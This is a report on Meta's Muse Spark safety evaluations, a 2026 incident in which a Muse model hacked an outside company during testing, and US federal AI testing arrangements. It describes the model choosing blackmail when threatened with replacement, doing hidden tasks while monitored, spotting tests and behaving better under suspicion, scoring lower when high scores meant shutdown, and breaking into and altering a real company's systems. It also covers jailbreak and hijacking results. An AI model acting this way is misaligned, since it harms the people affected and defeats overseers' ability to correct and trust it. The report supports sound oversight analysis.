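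The safeguards did well in Meta's tests. On BioTIER, a set of 501 risky biology prompts, Meta's finished product refused 98% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 refused about 95%, GPT-5.4 about 75% and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 60%. The framework's example of a pass mark is 80%, or 40% when testers use standard tricks to get around refusals. Meta's product still refused more than 90% of the time when testers used those tricks.

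But those tricks came from fixed templates. Meta had not tested the safeguards against Muse Spark's most serious risk, chemical and biological requests, with attacks that adapt to the model's answers, the kind most likely to defeat them. It listed such attacks as something it might investigate later. In a separate test of forbidden requests in general, an AI attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark without the product's extra filters, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6.

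In its April tests, Meta also assumed that users had no access to the weights. The results are little evidence of what someone could do by retraining a downloaded copy, which the framework requires Meta to consider before it publishes a model's weights.

### From moderate to high in cybersecurity

Meta's cyber tests start with self-contained hacking puzzles, and a model that solves enough of them moves on to realistic attacks. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the 40 puzzles in a public set called Cybench on the first attempt, against 93% for Claude Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, which uses known flaws in real software, Muse Spark scored 43.5% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, ran Muse Spark through ten simulated attacks on whole networks, 20 times each. The model completed none of them, although it solved 19 of 27 smaller challenges that each tested a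 single skill. Meta rated the cyber risk moderate even without safeguards.

That rating lasted about three months. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, the updated model solved 92.9% of the Cybench puzzles and 59% of the CyberGym tasks. Meta was also starting to sell access to outside developers, who could connect the model to their own tools. Meta could no longer rule out that the model without safeguards would merit a high rating, so it adopted that rating as a precaution.

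| Risk area | Muse Spark without safeguards (April) | Muse Spark 1.1 without safeguards (July) | Both models with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | High | High | Moderate or lower |
| Cybersecurity | Moderate or lower | High, as a precaution | Moderate or lower |
| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

Muse Spark 1.1 was still well behind the best AI models at hacking. In a test of writing working exploits for known flaws, it completed 5 of 869 tasks within two hours, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 216. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers another variant, which coordinates several AI agents on one problem, and gives it the same ratings as the original Muse Spark.

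### Loss of control and tests the model recognized

To assess loss of control, Meta asks whether a model could defeat either testing before release or automated monitoring afterwards. In one experiment, testers gave Muse Spark an ordinary task and a hidden second task, and told it that another AI was watching. With no monitor, it completed both tasks in 36.2% of runs. A monitor that could see its actions and answers cut this to 8.8%, and one that could also read its reasoning cut it to under 2%. Meta had set 60% as its threshold for concern.

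Another, less comforting test put the model in charge of a fictional company's email and threatened it with replacement or with orders that conflicted with its goal, which it could avoid only by doing something harmful, such as blackmail. Muse Spark took a harmful action in 47.7% of 234 cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 51%, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. The framework gives 50% as an example of an acceptable maximum, though only for models more capable than Muse Spark. Meta pointed out that its product did not yet let the model act on its own in this way. By July, the figure had fallen to 1.1% with Muse Spark 1.1.

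Results like these are only useful if a model behaves the same way outside the test. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognized tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before. In its written reasoning, the model called scenarios "alignment tests", named Apollo, and gave the test as a reason to behave well. Apollo could not tell how much of this good behavior would continue in ordinary use.

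Meta compared runs in which the model voiced suspicion with runs in which it did not. The difference was statistically significant in three of its evaluations, and the suspicious runs scored better in all three. One of these evaluations tests whether a model declines questions it has no basis for answering. The model correctly declined 82% of the time when it voiced suspicion and 57% of the time when it did not. Meta warned that something else could explain the gap, since a badly disguised question might be both easier to recognize and easier to answer well.

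The problem seems to have been much smaller in the tests that mattered most for the launch. Muse Spark voiced suspicion that it was being tested in at most 2.1% of answers on any of the chemical and biological tests that Meta checked. However, when testers told it that models with too much dangerous knowledge faced restriction or shutdown, its scores on those subjects fell by two to four percentage points on average. The drop was significant in only two of six sets of questions, but lower scores would make a dangerous model look safer. Meta's method would also miss cases where a model recognized a test without saying so.

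### Who else tested Muse Spark

Besides Faculty, Irregular and Apollo, Meta consulted Deloitte, Frontier Design and SecureBio on biological and chemical risks. Charlemagne Labs tested how well the model could manipulate people in scams, and Gray Swan tested whether hidden instructions could hijack it. All eight organizations are private.

These organizations did substantive work. Irregular tested network attacks with its own methods, and Meta found no significant difference when it repeated the tests with a different setup. Meta put Apollo's finding on the first page of its report, even though it was embarrassing. But Meta decided what to ask these organizations and how to weigh their answers, and it withheld details of its safeguards to avoid helping attackers. Readers therefore have to trust Meta's judgment on whether the safeguards are good enough.

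### The incident in August

On 5 August 2026, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Meta as blaming "a misconfiguration" by Irregular that gave the model internet access. The model then used a security flaw to break into the other company's service. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* notes that Meta did not say which model was involved. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies it as Muse Spark 1.1, citing people familiar with the matter, one of whom said the model had also changed things in the victim's internal systems.

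OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed similar incidents, and Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, introduced the news as a familiar story. Irregular told Reuters that the cause was the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Irregular also said the model had not escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off testing environment) or done anything sophisticated.

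Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator from Delaware, took a much graver view in a letter to Zuckerberg on 7 August. She wrote that the models in all three companies' incidents had planned and carried out attacks on real systems without specific direction, and called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. The two accounts are compatible. The connection was already open, so the model didn't have to break out, but nobody had told it to attack a real company. It was taking part in a hacking exercise, and neither Meta nor Irregular said in its statement whether the model had mistaken the company for part of the exercise.

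The incident also shows that a low test score offers little reassurance. According to Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 had succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts in Irregular's simulated network attacks. It still got into a real company's systems, probably because many real systems are easier to break into than tests that experts design to be hard.

An agreement with CAISI would probably not have prevented this. It would have given CAISI access to Meta's models, but the public accounts of such agreements don't mention how a company's contractors set up their computers. Federal testing could even add to the danger, since CAISI also needs models with weakened safeguards and has to contain them. An agreement might have made it easier for Meta to tell the government quickly what had happened. Blunt Rochester asked Meta whether it had notified any federal agency, and gave the company until 7 September to answer.

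### What federal testers could add

The government's main advantage is its officials' specific knowledge, which Meta acknowledged in a footnote to its framework. Meta wrote that identifying certain catastrophic risks "will necessarily include working with government officials" because of that knowledge. It published this 11 weeks before the Times reported that it had no testing agreement.

Federal review could add expertise on nuclear weapons, for example. Meta had not set a risk threshold for them and was still considering whether and how to test for them, partly because it thought the main obstacle for an attacker was getting the materials. The national laboratories on CAISI's taskforce know far more about nuclear weapons than a technology company's consultants. Officials who have studied real plots might also help with the biological tests, where Meta's experts could not agree on how much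 help from a model was too much.

Another benefit of secret tests is that a model may be less likely to suspect it is being tested. Muse Spark voiced suspicion in 17.6% of samples from public tests and 1% of samples from Meta's unpublished ones, according to one part of the April report, while the summary gives 19.8% and 2%. Meta offers two explanations. The model may have seen discussions of the public tests in its training data, which is unlikely with a classified test, or Meta's own scenarios may have been more realistic. If realism is the main reason, secrecy alone would not help, and federal testers would also have to write convincing scenarios.

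CAISI could also compare companies' models in ways that Meta could not. Meta didn't run its most sensitive weapons questions on rivals' closed models, because that would have meant sending the questions to competitors' servers. On other tests, Claude refused so often that Meta left it out of the comparison. Meta also couldn't check whether rival models recognized tests as often as Muse Spark did, because it couldn't read their full reasoning. With agreements from all six companies, CAISI could put the same questions to versions of each model with fewer safeguards. It could then tell whether Muse Spark was unusually dangerous or typical, which Meta's report leaves partly open.

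Independence is only a limited argument for federal review. CAISI doesn't depend on Meta for contracts, as a private testing firm might, but it still has reasons to stay on good terms with American AI companies. It is their main contact in the government, and the Commerce Department, which oversees it, wants them to succeed.

#### What CAISI found at OpenAI and Anthropic

CAISI's earlier work gives a fair idea of what Meta might have gained. The two flaws it found in OpenAI's systems in 2025 were in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's engineers first thought existing protections made the flaws harmless, but CAISI showed that an attacker could get past those protections by also hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where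 they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

Anthropic gave CAISI and its British counterpart early access to the filters that block dangerous requests, such as those about weapons. The testers found several ways of disguising such requests, including a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many different requests. Anthropic fixed the weaknesses. In response to the universal jailbreak, it redesigned the safeguards instead of just blocking that method.

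Both cases are relevant to Muse Spark. Meta relied on refusals and filters to lower the model's chemical and biological risk from high, and had tested those safeguards in these two areas with a fixed set of attacks. CAISI's specialists were good at finding new attacks. Agent hijacking became a more pressing problem in July, when developers could first connect Muse Spark 1.1 to their own tools.

But Meta could make progress on such problems without the government. In one test of hidden instructions, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time against the April model and 0.7% of the time against the July model. The adaptive attacks on forbidden requests, which had been a weakness in April, succeeded only 0.5% of the time in July. CAISI might still have found something that Meta and its contractors had missed, as it did at OpenAI.

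### The limits of a federal review

Time is one limit on federal review, since a review under the June order lasts at most 30 days and CAISI's agreements have no published minimum. Testers can run existing tests in that time, but they would struggle to design new ones for an ability nobody expected. Results also go out of date quickly. A review of Muse Spark in April would probably have found moderate hacking skills, as Meta did, but that finding no longer applied by July. To be of much use, an agreement would have to cover updates as well as major new models.

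CAISI would also have had to spread its small budget across six American developers and its work on Chinese models, while Meta could pay half a dozen specialist firms to work on a single model.

The public might not have learned much from an agreement with CAISI, because CAISI's results are confidential and officials had reportedly paused its public reports in June. Meta's own reports on Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 are a far better source for anyone outside the government. Each runs to more than 100 pages and includes many unflattering numbers. Still, CAISI's confidentiality is a pity, because published federal tests are useful to other developers. For example, Meta designed one of its biology tests to replicate tests that the American and British institutes ran on other companies' models in 2024.

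Federal testing doesn't guarantee that safeguards will work, as the jailbreak of Fable 5 showed. Testers can't prove that they have found every weakness, particularly when outsiders will have far more time to look.

CAISI also could not have stopped a launch. Wang could have ignored a warning that Muse Spark's biological safeguards were too weak. That would have been awkward, though, because the Commerce Department would also have known about the problem and might have used export controls, as it did with Fable 5 in June.

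## Did Meta sign later, and on what terms?

No announcement of a testing agreement between Meta and CAISI had surfaced by early December 2026, more than five months after Meta said it hoped to sign soon. In the meantime, Meta attended a White House meeting on 4 August about the review framework under the June order, and Fortune reported that the companies there agreed to the framework. On 29 September Zuckerberg signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a page of safety commitments that he had reportedly drafted. Neither the framework nor the accord requires Meta to give the government a model before release.

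| | Testing agreement with CAISI | August framework | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Meta join? | No announcement of a signature | Reportedly agreed on 4 August | Signed on 29 September |
| Best evidence | Meta's statement of 23 June that it hoped to sign | Fortune's account of the meeting | The published text and signatures |
| What a company takes on | Giving CAISI early access to major new models | A voluntary procedure for giving the government a closed model for up to 30 days | Internal controls, with checks by a company team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
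| Who examines the models or controls | CAISI and other agencies | Officials from several parts of the government | The company and the auditor it hires |

### The testing agreement after June

The last clear evidence about the testing agreement is Meta's statement on 23 June that it was still working through the details. Since then, neither Meta nor the Commerce Department seems to have announced a signature or said that the talks had ended.

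This silence is some evidence that Meta did not sign. NIST had announced its agreements with the other five companies, and both sides would have had a reason to publicize one with Meta. The Commerce Department could have shown that its voluntary program now included every company on the Times's list, and Meta could have ended an awkward story.

It is weak evidence, though, because CAISI's public record has gaps. The March briefing counted a memorandum that nobody had announced, and in its May announcement NIST mentioned the new terms for its earlier partners only in passing. The pause on public reports that Gizmodo described applied to reviews and may not have covered agreements, but an office under that instruction might well have kept a new agreement quiet too.

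The talks may also have become less urgent once the White House had its own framework. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, written soon after the August meeting, reported that the White House was still deciding what roles NIST and CISA would play in evaluating models. Until it decided, Meta could not easily tell how much of the testing CAISI would do, or whether a separate agreement with CAISI would add much.

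Meta seems somewhat more likely not to have signed than to have signed secretly, mainly because it had publicly said it wanted to sign and would have gained from announcing that it had. If Meta did sign, its terms probably resemble the other companies', which allow access to models before and after release and keep the results confidential. Meta could have negotiated exceptions, but there is no public evidence of any.

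### The meeting on 4 August

On Monday 3 August the White House said it had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios did not name Meta among the companies that commented, although an official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three.

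According to a Politico report that Campus Technology relayed, the three companies that were early readers wanted developers to be able to keep running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, without government interference while a model is in development, and the White House agreed. Meta presumably wanted the same thing, since it was updating Muse Spark about every four weeks, but these three competitors had done the negotiating.

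Meta may have first seen the details at the meeting. Semafor reported earlier that day that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, so Semafor probably meant that those three had not seen the finished version.

Accounts of the meeting agree that Meta was there but differ on how senior the attendees were and which other companies came. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) listed executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* called the meetings "staff-level", so it is unclear whether the people Meta sent could commit the company to anything. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’*, added Microsoft and various smaller companies to the list. A source told Nolan that only a handful of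 companies were in the room when officials went through the framework. Axios wrote of "meetings" in the plural, so the smaller companies may have attended a different session.

#### Did Meta agree to the framework?

Nolan wrote in Fortune two days later that the companies at the meeting "agreed to the proposed arrangement". Nolan listed Meta among the attendees, so by this account Meta agreed too. Campus Technology was more cautious, reporting that the White House announced no agreements afterwards and that no participant had publicly described a final one. Forlini, writing for Fortune on the day of the meeting, was unsure whether the framework was finished and described it as a process companies "may choose" to join.

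These accounts can all be true if the companies accepted the framework informally. Their representatives could have said in a meeting that the terms looked acceptable without signing anything, leaving the White House with no agreement to announce. Informal acceptance is also more plausible than a formal commitment because Meta had apparently not seen the details before that day. After weeks or months of negotiating with CAISI over access to its models, a company would be unlikely to sign a second set of terms on the afternoon it first read them.

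A press account carried by the AI Now Institute lists Meta among the companies "taking part in the process", which suggests that Meta accepted in some form. But taking part could mean only that Meta received the document. When Campus Technology wrote its article, Meta had not yet publicly described any commitment of its own under the framework.

Even if Meta had fully accepted the framework, it would have committed to less than a testing agreement requires. Because submitting a model is optional, Meta could approve of the framework in August and decline to submit a model in October without breaking any publicly known promise.

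Some of the reported conditions would give a developer reason to hesitate. According to Nolan, an assortment of administration officials would run each review, with no single agency in charge. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, which Nolan took to mean the developer's own employees. If that is right, Meta's engineers could lose some or all of their access to their newest model for as long as a month. This would hinder a company that wants to use the model internally or is already building its successor, though it would also reduce the risk of an accident with a model that nobody outside the company has checked.

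### What stayed secret, and who objected

The June order required some of the secrecy by classifying the process for measuring a model's hacking skills. Axios reported that the threshold at which a model counts as covered is also classified, for officials to share with developers "as appropriate". The order did not classify the framework itself, but the White House chose not to publish it. An official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them."

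Outsiders therefore didn't know which companies would become "trusted partners" with early access to the most capable models, or whether foreign governments could qualify. The European Union declined to comment to Axios, and the United Kingdom did not respond. Companies outside the process could not read the terms, and Semafor pointed out that they might have to decide whether to opt in to a framework nobody had briefed them on.

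Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the secrecy "baffling" and argued that "secret, voluntary rules" could not regulate such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency in charge so that the public could see and question its work. The bill would put oversight of the most advanced models under civilian leadership.

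Five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) had written to the administration the day before the meeting. They asked how officials would determine that a model was a national security risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models could drive customers to Chinese ones. The senators wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, by 2 September. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported on it.

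The best defense of the secrecy is that publishing a test of hacking skills could help attackers choose a model, as Campus Technology conceded. This is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, and perhaps the threshold, but not to hide which companies have joined, how long reviews take or who can see the results. A list of participants would have shown whether Meta had joined, and it wouldn't have helped attackers.

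### Did the government test later Muse models?

Meta could have shared its newer models as a goodwill gesture without signing anything, but it seems not to have said publicly that it gave the government a Muse model before launch.

For comparison, the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 was released on 9 July, according to Forlini. The government's involvement had been in the news since June. On 21 July, Google said it had made 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model named for its use in cybersecurity, available to the government before releasing it.

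Both companies had testing agreements with CAISI, and the new framework did not yet exist. They may therefore have given access under those agreements, but Forlini does not specify which agencies were involved or what they found. A company can evidently disclose that a review took place without revealing much about it. If federal officials did test a Muse model, Meta could probably have said so too, and after the June headlines it had more reason to than Google.

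Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on the same day that GPT-5.6 came out. Officials choosing which to review first would have had an obvious reason to start with OpenAI's model, which was far better at writing exploits. Forlini's short list of recent government reviews includes nothing from Meta, but it was background in a story about the August meeting and may have been incomplete.

The calendar limits what the framework could have done for the models that followed:

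- Muse Spark 1.2 came out on 5 August, the day after the meeting, which left no time for a review under the new terms.
- Muse Spark 1.3 came out on 2 September, 29 days after the meeting. A full 30-day review would not have fitted, but a shorter one would.
- Muse Wonder came out on 12 October, almost ten weeks after the meeting. It was the first closed Muse model that Meta could have submitted for the full period.

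It is not publicly known whether Meta offered Muse Wonder to the government. Muse Spark Open followed three days later, but it falls outside the framework because it is an open-weight model.

### The accord that Zuckerberg drafted

In June, Meta was the last on the list of six companies in CAISI's program, but its chief executive reportedly wrote the September accord that the others signed.

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and another guest at a White House state dinner. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) identifies the guest as House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to Zuckerberg at the dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping in the week before the signing. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who helped gather support. Zuckerberg also sent a draft to other executives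 before they met Trump for lunch on 29 September.

This account is better sourced than most of the June story. Gold had one source and two more who confirmed it, and Politico separately cited five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Some of the same people may have spoken to both outlets. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text, so Zuckerberg was probably its main author but not its only one. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

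The text fits on a page, with a second page for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Zuckerberg, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Elon Musk for xAI. Trump signed too. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models are to set up four layers of control:

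1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
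4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

The risks in the first layer closely match the ones CAISI tests for, but here the company does the testing. The hacking language was topical after the recent break-ins by models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord may be more useful for that problem than a testing agreement, because an auditor examining a company's controls has a reason to look at how its contractors run tests.

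Meta already did some of what the accord calls for by hiring outside firms, but those firms mostly tested the model. The accord's auditor is supposed to judge whether the company's whole monitoring system works. The board committee could also add oversight at Meta, because independent directors would receive reports on work that Alexandr Wang both leads and approves. Nothing in the published accounts indicates that the committee or the auditor could block a release.

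The structure resembles the board oversight Zuckerberg proposed for Meta in his August essay. In September he persuaded five other companies to accept something similar. He told reporters outside the White House that the companies had agreed on "robust internal controls" and that auditors would report to company boards, according to *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. He also called the accord "a start".

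Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it has no penalties, and the original text had no deadlines. Signing such a page of principles takes much less legal work than deciding who may handle an unreleased model. That helps explain how six competitors could agree to it within about a week of the dinner, while Meta and CAISI had not announced an agreement after months.

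The accord's signatories also differ from CAISI's list of companies with testing agreements. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord, although its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was at the lunch. Amazon did not sign either, although its founder, Jeff Bezos, also attended. Nvidia signed, but NIST's 2024 and 2026 announcements of testing agreements do not include it. Zuckerberg's signature on the accord therefore does not show that Meta had also reached an agreement with CAISI.

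### The deadlines set in December

On 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates for the accord's main commitments. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and so leads the follow-up from outside the Commerce Department, where Meta had been negotiating over CAISI's agreement.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review whether it is complying with the accord, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, another Reuters story.

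These dates let outsiders check in January whether Meta has announced a roadmap and perhaps whether it has named an auditor. But the commitments are easy to meet on paper. Stan pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so Meta could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The minimum standards are internal, and the public account of them gives no common level that all six companies must reach. The deadline for the board meeting is only a target.

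The pledges also remain voluntary, even with the new dates. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding". If Meta missed a deadline, it would probably face bad publicity and an uncomfortable meeting with the task force. That may be enough to make Meta hire an auditor on time, particularly as Zuckerberg was the accord's main author, but it would give the auditor little help in a dispute with Meta over what the auditor may see.

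### Does Meta have to submit models before release?

Meta has no known obligation to give the federal government a model before release. The accord comes closest to a firm promise, since Zuckerberg signed it and it now has deadlines, but none of its four layers involves giving the government a model. The auditor reports to the company's board, and the published accounts do not mention any duty to send the findings to federal officials. Officials could therefore learn less about a Muse model from the accord than from a single CAISI evaluation.

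The "evaluator" in the third layer could in principle be a government office, but the December commitment to "hire" an external auditor suggests a private firm. A company could presumably use the same firm that already tests its models, unless the independence standards turn out to be strict. Meta could also give its models to CAISI without violating the accord.

The August framework involves the government, but submission is optional. A testing agreement would be the closest thing to a standing arrangement for early access, but it is also voluntary.

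Campus Technology argued that leading developers might still have little commercial choice if officials came to expect participation, and listed federal contracts, research funding and export controls among the government's means of pressure. Export controls like those Commerce used against Anthropic are a more serious threat to Meta than lost contracts.

A binding duty would probably need a new law. According to Mascellino, the signatories accepted in the accord that it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. That would make internal controls and private audits compulsory, but Congress would have to add a separate requirement for Meta to show its models to the government before releasing them.
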